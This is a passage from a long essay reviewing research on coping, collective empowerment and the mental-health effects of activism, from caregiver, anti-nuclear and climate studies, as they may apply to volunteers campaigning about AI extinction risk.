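Most real volunteers probably want both practical results and a sense of meaning, as the caregivers in San Francisco did. Giving a partner an injection for pain was a very practical way of coping, and the men also rated how far caring for him showed their love and made them feel needed. The injection could serve both purposes, so it makes no sense to single out one as the true reason for it.

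Volunteers who expect to fail are harder to classify, but their work can still be problem-focused coping, because a person can work hard for a 5% chance when enough depends on it. The Phoenix volunteer thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die, yet still meets legislators in the hope of changing a law. Only someone certain of failure would have to find the whole point of the work elsewhere, perhaps in solidarity or in refusing to go along with something wrong.

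Judged by its purpose, retraining for a job in AI safety only to quiet guilt is emotion-focused coping rather than either of these kinds, because the aim is to change a feeling. One test is whether the person would still want the job if the guilt vanished overnight. If they would, because protecting people matters to them, the guilt was only drawing attention to a value they already held. If they wouldn't, the guilt may come back, since there is always more that a person could do about extinction. Greenberg borrows the term "dirty fuel" for this kind of motivation. He concedes that it often gets results, but thinks the psychological strain can eventually burn people out.

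People also shift from one kind of coping to another without noticing. A volunteer may join a campaign to change a law, fail, and stay for the friends and the sense of standing for something. There is nothing wrong with that, but it helps to notice the shift, because otherwise the volunteer may keep defending the campaign's tactics even though they stay for the company.

### When the campaign loses

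If a legislature votes down a bill to regulate AI after a year of campaigning, volunteers who coped mainly by trying to pass it have failed at the thing that was supposed to ease their distress. If the goodness-of-fit hypothesis is right, carrying on could now make them feel worse. But they may also learn something useful, such as that they lobbied the wrong committee, and do better next year.

A volunteer who acted on a value has not failed in the same way, because losing the vote doesn't change the fact that they spoke up. The San Francisco study offers some evidence that this sort of meaning survives a loss. Men who had found more positive meaning in caring for their partners, for example by feeling that they had grown or become closer, recovered faster from depressed mood after their partners died. Losing a vote is not like losing a partner, though, and the volunteer may have to go through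 it again next spring.

Trust is probably more fragile, because someone who got through the year by believing that politicians would do the right thing loses that belief when they vote no. Ojala's questionnaire mostly measures this kind of meaning, and nobody gave it to activists just before and just after a defeat, so we can't tell much from her results about which people a lost campaign would hurt most. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by surveying members of a group like PauseAI US in the weeks around a vote they care about.

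The caregiver research also gives some reason to keep using problem-focused coping when a situation looks hopeless. This kind of coping was especially helpful in the weeks just before a partner died, when the men had least control. It often took the form of a to-do list, which gave them a sense of mastery even though they could not prevent the death. Making flyers and booking rooms may do the same for a campaigner. The list seems to have helped because the tasks were real and somebody needed them done, so invented busywork may not help.

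### Whether finding meaning weakens the motive to act

Fear motivates people to act, so someone who has learned to live with the danger through meaning-focused coping might stop trying to reduce it.

Research on climate change mostly suggests the opposite. Among the 12-year-olds Ojala studied, those who used more meaning-focused coping did more for the environment. The same was true of the older teenagers, even after she controlled for their values, gender and other kinds of coping. Ojala and Bengtsson (2019), in *Young People's Coping Strategies Concerning Climate Change*, found the same link among 705 late adolescents. In the Finnish study, it was the hopeful and trusting participants who took more action as their distress rose.

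But the behaviour in the 2012 study consisted of things like recycling, cycling to school and asking parents to buy organic food, which children can do while trusting scientists to handle the rest. AI risk offers hardly any equivalent, so someone who trusts the companies' researchers to make AI safe would naturally conclude that they have nothing left to do themselves. Revising goals could also reduce action. A mother who decides that time with her children is what matters now has coped well and may reasonably leave the campaign. So whether meaning-focused coping reduces action probably depends on the form it takes. Trust and changed priorities might reduce it, but acting on one's values hardly can, since that is itself action.

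Meaning can also distort judgement in a way the climate studies don't address. Greenberg tells 80,000 Hours that people find it incredibly attractive to feel they have special knowledge that matters to the fate of the world, and that sharing it can connect them to a community. Someone who gets that feeling and community from their work on AI would lose a great deal if they learned that the danger was small or that their project wasn't helping, so they have a reason to avoid finding out. A volunteer who judges the work only by whether it expresses their values may also spend years on a method that does nothing. Meaning seems to help people keep going much more than it helps them choose what to do.

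Greenberg responds to the worry about motivation by arguing that fear is a poor motive for long work. In the interview with Rodriguez, he says fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, and that years of it harm their health and judgement. He recommends acceptance, by which he means that people stop mentally rebelling against reality so that they can act within it. His example is a patient with a probably terminal illness who accepts the odds and then does everything possible to improve them. He also points to his grandfather, who had good reason to fear that the Nazis would take over the world, and went to fight them.

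These are illustrations rather than evidence, and just as many other patients may accept the odds and stop treatment. The studies of low-control stressors found less distress among people who practised acceptance, but they didn't measure whether those people went on to do more. Greenberg's argument is most persuasive against someone who thinks that calm means failing to take the danger seriously. He asks them to imagine a dial that controls their fear but not the danger, and to choose a setting. Rodriguez, who had been drawn to the idea that great fear was the correct response, says she would turn hers down a long way, though not to zero.

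This sort of acceptance still requires a little hope. Greenberg thinks that anyone certain of doom is overconfident, and that anyone less than certain has something to work for. Rodriguez divides possible worlds into those where humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, those where there was never a serious problem, and those where people's efforts make a difference. She lets herself feel sad about the doomed worlds and acts as if she lives in a world where she can help.

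Some invented numbers show why this can be sensible. Suppose there is a 20% chance that effort matters. If it does, one project would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe and another a 1 in 2,000 chance. Their overall chances of preventing it are:

0.20 × 0.001 = 0.0002, and 0.20 × 0.0005 = 0.0001.

The first project is twice as good, and it would still be twice as good if the 20% were 2%. Someone choosing between the two can therefore ignore the doomed worlds without deceiving themselves about how likely those worlds are.

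Rodriguez's method doesn't work when the options would help in different futures. Lobbying for a treaty might need ten years to succeed, while emergency planning might matter only if there are two years left, so the person has to ask which future is more likely rather than which is nicer to think about. They also shouldn't act as if effort matters when deciding whether to save for retirement, because their savings would be useful in every future where AI turns out fine. Applying the method to these decisions could persuade someone to give up their pension for a project with a tiny chance of success, while believing they were only being hopeful.

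## Empowerment through acting with others

The person in those calculations picks a project alone, but people usually campaign together. When mofeien's anxiety came back, other campaigners and friends helped keep despair away. Psychologists who study protest use the term "empowerment" for the sense, gained through acting with others, of being able to change one's situation.

Empowerment is easy to confuse with several related ideas. Suppose a volunteer is about to testify on an AI bill. If she believes she can get through her three minutes without freezing, she has self-efficacy, or confidence in her ability to do a particular task. If she believes her group can get the bill passed, she has collective efficacy. She could hope the bill passes without believing either, since hope only requires wanting something and thinking it possible. Empowerment comes from the acting itself, for instance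 when she leaves the hearing with forty others, feeling that people like them can make a legislature listen.

A volunteer's actual power depends on whether her actions change anything. The sponsor of a bill she supports may already have decided to drop it, and she would feel just as powerful until she found out. A letter she wrote months ago may also have changed a vote without her knowing.

### How protesters come to feel powerful

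Drury and Reicher (1999), in *The intergroup dynamics of collective empowerment*, argued that protest also produces the feeling of power that researchers had mainly treated as something people need before they will protest. People may therefore feel strong after a protest even if they expected very little when they arrived.

Their explanation is "collective self-objectification," which means that a group acts together to turn its view of who it is and how things should be into reality, usually against opposition. For example, villagers who think a field belongs to the village pull down a developer's fence and hold a picnic there, which makes the field theirs for at least that afternoon.

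Drury, Cocking and colleagues (2005), in *The phenomenology of empowerment in collective action*, asked activists why some protests had left them feeling powerful and others powerless. The activists mostly pointed to the experience of making their identity real, unity within the group, and support, or to a lack of these. Those who described making their identity real were also more likely to report positive emotions, while unity best predicted whether activists reported getting further involved.

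AI campaigners may find unity and support much more easily than the experience of putting their views into practice. A crowd outside an AI company's office can show that the public objects, but it can't take over a model the way villagers can take over a field.

Drury and Reicher also looked at what happens when protesters lose. In *Explaining enduring empowerment* (2005), they compared two events in a British campaign against a new road. Protesters took over land from the developers in one and were thrown off it in the other. The protesters came to describe both as victories and wanted to carry on after each, but for different reasons. Taking the land brought joy and made them confident, while being thrown off it brought despair and anger but left them more certain of being in the right.

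People can come out of a defeat empowered and still in despair, though defeat can also exhaust them. If AI campaigners react in the same way, a lost vote could leave them more committed and no less frightened, and measuring only their willingness to continue would miss the fear. The evidence comes from close observation and from activists' own explanations, which tell us more about those who stayed than about those who quit. Drury's group is fairly cautious. Its University of Sussex page, *Collective psychological empowerment*, describes a "possible link" between identity, positive emotion and wellbeing.

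### Five routes from the group to relief

There are at least five plausible ways a group might ease someone's distress about AI, and making them feel powerful is only one. Each leads to different predictions, so researchers could test which ones occur.

The simplest explanation for why acting with others might help is company. Someone who has kept a fear of extinction to themselves meets people who share it and stops feeling odd. If company is what helps, distress should fall more among people who write to legislators together than among people who write the same letters at home. But frightened people may also frighten one another, in which case dread would rise after meetings.

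A new identity could matter more. A man who saw himself as an anxious person may come to see himself as a campaigner, and then treat bad news about AI as a reason to make phone calls. Vestergren, Drury and Hammar Chiriac, in *How collective action produces psychological change and how that change endures*, followed 14 local people and 14 self-defined activists through an environmental campaign, and both groups described lasting changes in themselves. *The biographical consequences of protest and activism*, a review of 57 papers, likewise found that most such changes outlasted the protest, though some faded. But if identity explains the relief, the relief has to come after the change in how people see themselves. Evidence that volunteers felt better from their first evening, long before they called themselves campaigners, would count against this explanation.

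Groups also help members see small wins. Petrova (2026), in *Why some young people stick with social causes while others fade away*, describes interviews with 30 young Americans, one of whom had taken coats to people in need and felt that this was "actually making a difference." It is harder to tell whether a leaflet about AI has helped anyone. If wins bring relief, volunteers' moods should improve in weeks when a legislator agrees to meet them and worsen in weeks when nobody replies. The road protesters are some evidence against the idea that relief depends on wins, because they felt empowered after an event that most people would call a loss.

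For someone whose family changes the subject whenever AI comes up, being believed may itself be a relief. It could also be alarming, since a person who half hopes to be wrong about extinction may not sleep better after a member of Congress agrees with them. If dread rose after such meetings, or if a kind sceptic who listened for an hour helped just as much, being believed would not be what helps.

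The last route to relief is facing a feared task. The Phoenix volunteer did this by handing out flyers, which resembled exposure treatment. If confident speakers got as much relief from volunteering as shy ones, exposure could not be the main reason volunteering helps, because confident speakers have no stage fright to lose.

Most volunteers get some of all five at once, so a survey showing that they feel better would not explain why. If the benefit comes mostly from company, a frightened person could get it from a support group, or possibly from an unrelated group such as a choir.

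### Happier activists and a letter about cafeteria food

Malte Klar and Tim Kasser's *Some Benefits of Being an Activist* (2009) is the study people cite most often for the benefits of activism. Kasser, a psychologist at Knox College, summarises it in Transcend's *Making a Difference Makes You Happy*. He and Klar first surveyed about 340 American students, then 718 adults, half of them from an online registry of activists and half from the general community, matched to the activists demographically. They asked how committed people were to activism, how central it was to their identity, and what they had done or planned to do, from emailing an official to getting arrested.

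People who scored higher on activism had more pleasant emotions, were more satisfied with life, and felt freer, more competent and more connected to others. These links remained after Klar and Kasser controlled for age, race, education and political orientation. By a stricter measure, 28% of the activists were thriving, compared with 18% of the community sample. Activism that risked arrest or injury had no consistent link with wellbeing.

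Two things limit what this means for people distressed about AI. First, as Klar and Kasser recognised, cheerful, well-connected people may be more likely to become activists. Second, activism went with more good feelings, but Pacific Standard's *Get Politically Engaged, Get Happy?* reports that activists did not consistently have fewer bad feelings than other people. Kasser was struck that activists could be well while also angry and upset, and the caregivers in San Francisco had a similar mixture of feelings. A frightened person who hears that action is an antidote to anxiety expects to feel less anxious, but these surveys give little reason to expect that.

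Klar and Kasser ran an experiment to test whether activism causes wellbeing. They had students write to the head of their college's dining services, and randomly assigned them to write about either ethical and political matters, such as whether the food was fairly traded, or how the food tasted. The students who wrote about politics then reported more vitality, meaning they felt more alert, energetic and alive. According to Shareable, the students who wrote about taste had stronger feelings about their subject, so the difference in vitality wasn't due to the political group caring more about theirs.

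Kasser's summary doesn't give an effect size, but it is possible to work out a rough minimum. There were 112 students in the activist group. If the other group was about as large, then in a simple comparison of averages the difference would count as statistically significant only if it were at least

1.97 × √(1/112 + 1/112) ≈ 0.26

standard deviations, where a standard deviation is a measure of how widely students' scores vary. By the usual convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium. So the lift in vitality was probably not trivial, but nothing here shows that it was large, and the groups did not differ much in wellbeing overall.

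A third group did neither task. Montague and Eiroa-Orosa (2017), in *Exploring the Role of Engagement on Well-Being and Personal Development*, say that the activist writers had more vitality than both other groups, but in their abstract, Klar and Kasser claim this only in comparison with the students who wrote about taste. Perhaps writing to a stranger about the taste of cafeteria food slightly lowered those students' vitality.

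Because students were randomly assigned their letters, the experiment can show that a small political act may make people feel livelier immediately afterwards. Surveys can't show this. But the experiment can't show how long the feeling lasts, and because each student did only one task, it doesn't cover the friendships, defeats and dropping out that can come with longer involvement. It also doesn't test empowerment as Drury and Reicher understand it, since the students didn't act as a group. The letters were about a cafeteria, and presumably none of the students feared for their lives or their families. It is less clear that someone who already lies awake thinking about AI would welcome feeling more alert.

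In a larger experiment with 545 American undergraduates, reported in *Proenvironmental Behavior Increases Subjective Well-Being*, students who worked environmentally friendly behaviour into their daily lives felt happier and found more meaning in life. But the effect was about the same as that of activities the researchers had picked specifically to make people feel good. Doing something worthwhile may well help, but perhaps no more than other pleasant or meaningful activities.

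### Voting, volunteering and activism compared

A 2019 study by Parissa Ballard, Lindsay Till Hoyt and Mark Pachucki covered a much longer period. It used a nationally representative survey of 9,471 young Americans, aged 18 to 27 when interviewers asked about their civic activities, according to ScienceBlog. Six years later, those who had voted or volunteered had fewer symptoms of depression and healthier habits than similar people who hadn't.

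Like voters and volunteers, activists went on to get more education and earn more, but unlike them, they showed no advantage in mental health. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that activists also had more risky habits, such as substance use. Hoyt suggests that young activists may become frustrated when change is slow. Ballard, quoted in Wake Forest Baptist's *Civic Engagement Can Help Teens Thrive Later in Life* (2018), makes the same guess but says the study couldn't determine the reason. She advises parents to help their children stay passionate but manage their expectations about short- and long-term goals.

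Frustration is a plausible explanation, and would apply with some force to AI, where campaigners want companies to change course within a few years. But people who go on marches may also be bolder than average to begin with, and so may be more willing to use drugs.

The result for voting is a reason to interpret all three results cautiously. Voting takes perhaps an hour every year or two, which seems unlikely to protect anyone from depression six years later. A more likely explanation is that young people whose lives are going well vote more. If that explains much of the result for voting, it could also explain the result for volunteering. The study is better evidence against assuming that activism has the same benefits as other civic activities than it is evidence that activism does harm.

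### Despair work and the anti-nuclear movement

People frightened of extinction have organised before. In the late 1970s Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism and anti-nuclear campaigner, began developing what she called despair work, based on methods for helping individuals through grief. Participants met in groups and spoke about their fear and sorrow for the world before considering what they might do. Macy thought that people who suppressed such feelings went numb, and that voicing them together gave them the energy to act. Trainers have since adapted the method for campaigns about climate change and rainforests.

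Macy therefore had people in her workshops face their despair first and act afterwards, whereas the PauseAI US volunteer tells newcomers that action is the antidote. The volunteer's own story fits Macy's order at least as well, since the volunteer broke down before deciding to start a local group. But Macy based her case on her experience of running workshops rather than on controlled trials, so it is hard to say how many people the workshops helped.

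The evidence on how anti-nuclear activists felt is better. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys. In one, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three. Most Americans expected to die in a nuclear war, yet they seldom worried about it and did nothing to prevent it. Activists, a category that included people who had only written to Congress or given money, thought about nuclear war far more often and pictured it more concretely. They believed citizens working together could prevent it, though they did not believe anyone would survive it, and they felt that family and friends supported them.

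In several of the studies, activists reported more worry, anxiety and anger than other people, but less hopelessness. If AI campaigners are similar, the claim that "Action is the antidote to anxiety" would fit hopelessness better than anxiety. But activism may not have caused these differences, because people who already have some hope are more likely to join a campaign, and people who worry more have more reason to join.

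In Fiske's review, people who supported disarmament were the most anxious. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought nuclear war was likely and unpreventable, but they expected to survive it and did not report being worried. Another group thought war was quite possible and unpreventable, and concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They too reported little anxiety, and their response looks much like meaning-focused coping.

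Only one of these nuclear-era studies, Boehnke and Wong's *Adolescent political activism and long-term happiness* (2011), followed people for decades. It used data from a German study in which participants were surveyed seven times over 21 years, starting in 1985, when they were 14 on average. Among participants who had seen nuclear war as a serious threat, those who had not been active in the peace movement reported worse mental health at the end than those who had. Boehnke and Wong conclude that not acting against a perceived threat is a long-term risk to mental health.

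This is the most encouraging result for anyone who recommends activism to frightened people, and later researchers have sometimes overstated it. *When does activism benefit well-being?*, a study of Hillary Clinton's voters after the 2016 election, cites it as showing that failing to act "leads to" poorer mental health. But the German teenagers were not randomly assigned to the peace movement. At 14, the activists already worried less than their classmates about their own lives, so they may have been heading for better mental health even without activism. Activism also didn't stop them worrying about the world. In their mid-thirties, well after the Cold War had ended, the former activists still worried about it relatively more than the others did.

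## What studies of climate activists found

Climate activism is the closest well-studied parallel to AI activism. Climate activists also fear a danger that threatens everyone, lies largely in the future, and depends mostly on governments and companies they can't control. They hear similar advice, too. According to *Climate distress and social identity*, the usual advice to people with climate distress is to act on their environmental values, preferably in a group that offers emotional support.

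*Scoping review* (Rodney-Wolf, Eisenschmidt and Schmitz, 2026) found 51 studies of climate anxiety and worry among people under 25, with more than 251,000 participants in 29 countries. Research on AI campaigners is far less developed, so anything the climate studies suggest about them is an inference.

### Surveying people once or several times

In 41 of those 51 studies, researchers surveyed people only once (a cross-sectional design). In nine, they followed the same people over time (a longitudinal design). Most of the evidence therefore comes from cross-sectional studies, which are worse than longitudinal ones at showing whether action relieves fear.

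A single survey that finds climate activists more anxious than other students can't show whether activism made them anxious or anxious people became activists. Researchers call the second possibility reverse causation. Something else, such as growing up in a town that floods often, may also have caused both. Selection can also make activists look more anxious than they are, if calm activists don't answer questionnaires about their feelings.

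Climate anxiety may be a cause of activism rather than a result of it. Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, asked 2,087 British adults how likely they were to take part in activism over the next year. On a five-point scale, people with high climate anxiety scored 1.23 points above people with none, after the researchers adjusted for age, education and general concern about the climate. These were intentions, and many people may not have acted on them, but it's plausible that frightened people look for something to do. *Examining the relationship between ecological anxiety and pro-environmental behavior* reports a similar link and raises the opposite possibility, that action intensifies anxiety when people feel their efforts make no difference.

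In *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?*, Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith (2025) used data on 5,146 people from the Bristol area, whom researchers have followed since before they were born. They compared people's concern about the climate at about age 30 with their depression, anxiety and wellbeing one or two years later. After they allowed for earlier mental health, personality, income and other differences, concern made almost no difference. It also didn't clearly matter how many things concerned people did for the climate, such as flying less, or whether they believed that such things helped. But the researchers counted only individual actions, so the study can't show whether protesting with others makes a difference.

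### Activism and the link between climate anxiety and depression

In *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (2022), Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues reported a late 2020 survey of 284 American students aged 18 to 35 that covered climate anxiety and activism. They measured two kinds of climate anxiety. The cognitive-emotional kind includes brooding about climate change, losing sleep over it, crying and having nightmares. The functional kind interferes with work, study or relationships. The students also reported their symptoms of depression and general anxiety over the past two weeks, individual actions such as recycling, and activism such as joining a rally or organising a petition. Because the pandemic had stopped many protests, they answered the activism questions for the time before it.

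Students who did more activism had more of both kinds of climate anxiety (correlations of .48 and .49). Activism had no clear link with symptoms of depression (.08) or general anxiety (.11).

Schwartz and colleagues then tested whether the link between cognitive-emotional climate anxiety and depression symptoms depended on how much activism students did. Among students who did relatively little, each extra point of anxiety, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with 3.33 more points of depression symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 24. The difference was 2.12 points among students who did an average amount of activism. Among the most active students it was 0.90 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

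Four invented students make this easier to see. The table gives their depression scores.

| | Little climate anxiety | A lot of climate anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Not an activist | Ana: 5 | Ben: 10 |
| Activist | Cara: 7 | Dev: 8 |

Ben's depression score is five points higher than Ana's, while Dev's is only one point higher than Cara's. Climate anxiety therefore goes with much more depression among the students who aren't activists, but hardly any more among those who are. Activism makes no difference to average depression, since each pair averages 7.5, or to climate anxiety, since Dev is just as anxious about the climate as Ben.

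In the survey by Schwartz and colleagues, activists had more climate anxiety, and activism did not clearly change the link between climate anxiety and general anxiety symptoms. However, one kind of climate anxiety was less closely linked to depression among activists. The survey therefore does not show that activism reduces anxiety. Wolstenholme and colleagues cite it when they suggest that activism could buffer against climate-related distress, but the buffer it found was only between that distress and depression.

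The buffer itself is uncertain. Schwartz and colleagues tested eight interactions, covering two kinds of climate anxiety, two kinds of action and two sets of symptoms, and only this one was statistically significant (p = .037). It explained an extra 1.3% of the variation in depression. If none of the eight effects existed and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one would still reach significance by luck would be

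1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34.

The tests overlapped, so the true probability is probably somewhat lower, but a result with these odds still needs to be replicated before anyone bases advice on it.

Even a reliable interaction wouldn't show that activism protects people. Schwartz and colleagues point out that people in mental distress may have less capacity for collective action, so depression may be keeping some people away from meetings. One of the most distressed students wrote about wanting to join a climate club but finding it very hard to meet people during the pandemic. That student's inactivity had little to do with depression, and loneliness may have made the distress worse.

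But depression doesn't always stop people from acting. For *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people*, Kaya, Hawkins and McCabe (2025) interviewed 27 British students, 11 of whom had strong symptoms of depression. Those 11 were more pessimistic about preventing climate change than the others, but reported doing more for the environment. The study was far too small to be conclusive.

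Individual action did not weaken the link between climate anxiety and depression. Students who did more of it had slightly fewer general anxiety symptoms after the researchers adjusted for other differences, but the scale used to measure individual action was crude. One of its five items measured guilt about wasting energy, which is a feeling rather than an action.

### Worse mental health among the more active

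Other surveys give less encouraging results for activism. Thomson and Roach (2023), in *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge*, surveyed 327 adults, mostly students in eastern Canada. People who took more collective action had more symptoms of depression (.29), anxiety (.27) and stress (.27). Individual action was not linked to any of the three. An earlier Australian study, conducted after severe bushfires, had linked collective action to distress, and Thomson and Roach found much the same in a region that had largely escaped such disasters.

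Some of this link probably reflects climate anxiety, which went with both collective action (.45) and depression (.46). Their published correlations allow a rough estimate of what would remain between collective action and depression if everyone had the same climate anxiety:

(0.29 − 0.45 × 0.46) ÷ √((1 − 0.45²)(1 − 0.46²)) ≈ 0.10.

Most of the activists' extra depression is associated with their greater climate anxiety. Activism may still have contributed to the depression by raising that anxiety.

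*Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* (Acquadro Maran, Innocenti and Begotti, 2026) compared 127 people who had done at least three kinds of activism in the past year with 175 who had done fewer. The more active group scored lower on a 25-point measure of wellbeing (14.74 against 16.39) and higher on climate worry (39.0 against 34.0, on a scale from 10 to 50), although the researchers had expected this group to have better mental health. The gap in wellbeing is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered between small and medium.

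The more active Italians also believed more strongly that young people together could do something about the climate. Among the more active, those with a stronger sense of this collective efficacy worried more. Acquadro Maran and colleagues suggest that people who think their group can make a difference may also feel more responsible for doing so.

Within each group, people with better wellbeing worried slightly more about the climate (.28 among the more active and .20 among the less active), so climate worry doesn't seem enough to explain the more active group's lower wellbeing. The results also call for caution because the researchers recruited partly through the social media pages of Fridays for Future, the youth climate movement, and counted donations and online posts as activism. Many of the "more active" may never have joined a protest.

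Results were more mixed in *Hope and Fear* (L'Engle, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026), a 2022 survey of 521 students at a Jesuit university in California. Activism was associated with more eco-anxiety (.36), measured as gloomy beliefs about the future, and with more trouble sleeping, studying or enjoying time with others because of the environment (.30). It was not associated with general optimism (.00). Yet 57% of the students agreed that addressing climate change helped them cope with their distress, and 68% said that connecting with like-minded people had helped them feel empowered.

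Both results could be true. Someone with back pain may rightly say that physiotherapy helps and still have a worse back than people who never need it. But people can also be wrong about what helps them, because they can't know how their lives would have gone without activism. The 57% also mostly weren't describing taking part in a movement, since only a quarter of the students had joined a climate protest. Far more had avoided buying a certain product or talked to someone about the environment. Only 17% of the invited students took part in the study, and they were probably more interested in the climate than the rest.

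### A year with British activists and volunteers

The most useful study so far is *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026), which followed people in the UK aged 16 to 35 for a year. Of the 241 participants, 151 described themselves as environmental activists, volunteers or both, and 90 were controls from the general population. Activists campaigned for social and political change, while volunteers worked to protect or improve particular places. All 241 filled in a survey in January 2024, and 159 took part again after six months and 127 after twelve.

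At the start, the active group had slightly better wellbeing than the controls, by 1.88 points, but thoughts about the climate interfered more with their daily lives. The table shows the later gap between an active participant and a control with the same starting score, after adjusting for age, gender, income, ethnicity and parents' education.

| | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
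| Climate distress | 5.38 higher | no clear difference (−4.21) |
| Impairment from climate distress | no clear difference (−0.71) | 5.52 lower |
| Wellbeing | 5.61 higher | 2.24 higher |
| General psychological distress | 3.74 lower | no clear difference (−1.14) |
| Social connection | 6.42 higher | no clear difference (−0.19) |
| Hope about the climate | 11.09 higher | no clear difference (1.90) |

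These figures are differences between activists and similar controls, not changes in the activists' own scores. Active participants ended the year with impairment scores 5.52 points lower than those of similar controls, but their own scores did not necessarily fall by that much. For example, if an activist and a control both started at 15, the gap would be 5.5 points if the activist fell to 12 and the control rose to 17.5, or if the activist stayed at 15 and the control rose to 20.5.

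At six months, the active group felt more anger, anxiety and sadness about climate change but had fewer symptoms of depression and general anxiety. Thompson and colleagues also looked at activists and volunteers separately. Both groups gained in wellbeing, connection and hope, but only the activists, whose work most resembles AI campaigning, became more distressed about the climate and less distressed in general. The Finnish adolescents also became more distressed about the climate after doing more for the environment than usual.

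The activists who kept journals or joined discussion groups also described mixed feelings. One wrote that they felt more empowered but "ever more daunted by the scale of what needs to happen." Another thought that dread and anger fade a little as people get more involved, and that the lightness of being in a community replaces them. Some members of the general public, by contrast, said they felt powerless and tried not to think about the climate.

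The best result after twelve months was that thoughts about the climate interfered less with the active group's sleep, work and relationships than with those of comparable controls. Thompson and colleagues report that "climate change distress and impairment" had fallen below its starting level. That is true of their combined scale relative to controls (−7.94), but most of the improvement was in impairment. Relative to controls, distress on its own was lower than at six months, but it was not clearly different once they adjusted for how people had felt at the start. General psychological distress was not clearly different either.

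### How much the British results can bear

The active participants in the study by Thompson and colleagues were already activists or volunteers when it began, and some may have been for years. "Six months" in the table therefore means six months after the first survey, not after a first protest. The study provides no evidence about how the first few weeks of a campaign would affect a frightened person who is deciding whether to join.

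The six-month gains also look oddly large. If activism added 5.61 points to wellbeing every six months, the active group should have started much more than 1.88 points ahead. By the end of the year, the advantage had shrunk and the large gain in hope had mostly disappeared. Conditions in mid-2024 may explain part of the pattern. The second survey took place in summer, when environmental volunteers can spend weekends outdoors with friends. 2024 was also the hottest year on record, and British activists were receiving long prison sentences in widely reported cases, which Thompson and colleagues think may have increased the activists' climate distress. The first and last surveys both took place in January, so the season is less likely to have affected the twelve-month comparison.

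Participants also chose their own group. The researchers found the activists and volunteers through environmental organisations' mailing lists and social media, which are unlikely to reach people who tried activism and quit because it made them miserable. The controls were more often Asian and more often had very low household incomes. The researchers adjusted for these differences and calculated that an unmeasured difference would have to be fairly strongly linked to both activism and the outcomes to explain the results. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out such a difference.

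Dropout is a bigger worry, because almost half of the participants had gone by the end. Imagine ten activists who all start with an impairment score of 15. Over the year five get worse and reach 20, while five improve and reach 10, so the average hasn't changed. If three of those who got worse are too exhausted to answer the last survey, the average among the remaining seven is

(2 × 20 + 5 × 10) ÷ 7 ≈ 12.9,

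and activism appears to have helped. Thompson and colleagues gave extra weight to participants who resembled those who had left, but they could match people only on what they knew at the start. In this example everyone started with the same score, so matching on it would not help. Dropout could also have hidden a benefit, if people who felt better lost interest in the surveys.

Chance may explain some of the weaker results, but it is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The main analysis included 28 comparisons with no adjustment for their number, and 14 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. The gain in wellbeing at twelve months was only just significant (p = .049), and its plausible values range from 0.01 points, which is effectively zero, to 4.46.

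The results on why activism might help are more surprising. Thompson and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits the difference between two groups into a part that runs through some third factor and a part that doesn't. They tested whether the active group's gains in social connection by six months explained its lower climate distress and impairment at twelve. For the combined scale, the two parts were

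4.13 (through connection) − 10.39 (everything else) = −6.26.

The part of the effect that ran through connection pointed towards more distress. Among otherwise similar participants, those who felt more connected at six months tended to be more distressed about the climate at twelve months. Hope showed the same pattern more strongly, with 9.67 points towards more distress and 15.73 points towards less. Connection did help with wellbeing, but accounted for only about 13% of that benefit.

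This doesn't fit the idea that campaigning eases fear by providing company and hope. Perhaps friends in a movement pass on more bad news, and people who are more hopeful in July are more disappointed by January. Both explanations are guesses, and these analyses included fewer than 100 people. But if the lower distress was real, something other than connection or hope must have produced it. Activists may have got used to thinking about climate change, or learned to limit how much of their lives it takes up, as several participants said they needed to do.

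### The parts of the claim that survive

These studies give the least support to the idea that action reduces fear of the danger itself. In the American, Canadian, Italian and Californian surveys, the more active people were more anxious or worried about the climate. Worry leading people to act could explain all of those results. It can't so easily explain why British activists became more distressed than controls who had started at the same level, though at best the extra fear seems to be temporary.

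The claim that activists can feel well in general while staying frightened has better support, and it also fits Klar and Kasser's surveys. It is still uncertain, because the Italian activists had lower wellbeing and the Canadian activists had more depression. It would be a mistake to promise a depressed person that protest will lift their mood.

Daily functioning may be the most promising outcome to study. The cross-sectional surveys and the first British survey linked activism to more interference with everyday life, but a year later the British activists were doing better than comparable controls. Troubled people may join and gradually learn to live with their fear, or those who never learned may have stopped answering the survey. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by following people from before they joined and keeping track of those who left.

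Based on this evidence, a volunteer coordinator could tell newcomers that campaigning may make life feel fuller, and that the danger may feel more frightening for some months. This is a cautious reading of a few studies of climate activists, and how well it applies to AI campaigners depends on how similar the two causes are.

### How the AI case differs

Climate volunteers can often see the results of their work, such as a planted hedge or a cleared pond, and they spend the day outdoors, which participants in the British study valued in itself. AI campaigning consists mostly of talking to people, writing to legislators and protesting, so its effects on campaigners will probably be closer to those seen in the British activists than in the volunteers, including the rise in fear. AI campaigners also have almost no equivalent of the recycling and energy-saving that was associated with slightly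 less general anxiety among American students.

The movements also differ greatly in size. Acquadro Maran and colleagues cite official figures of 116,628 young adults volunteering for the environment in Italy, whereas PauseAI Phoenix lists seven people at one of its meetings. Members of a small group have fewer potential friends in it and fewer people to take over when they need a rest. They may also feel that the cause depends on them personally. *Climate distress and social identity* describes a comparison between climate activism and a "minority tax", in which one group, such as young people, carries a burden that belongs to everybody. Seven people trying to prevent human extinction could feel that burden much more heavily.

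But members of a small movement are more likely to see the effect of their own work. A state representative drafted a bill after one meeting with the Phoenix volunteer. Few people who have walked in a large climate march have seen such a direct result. If visible results sustain campaigners, some AI volunteers may be better off than climate activists, at least while legislators are still forming their views.

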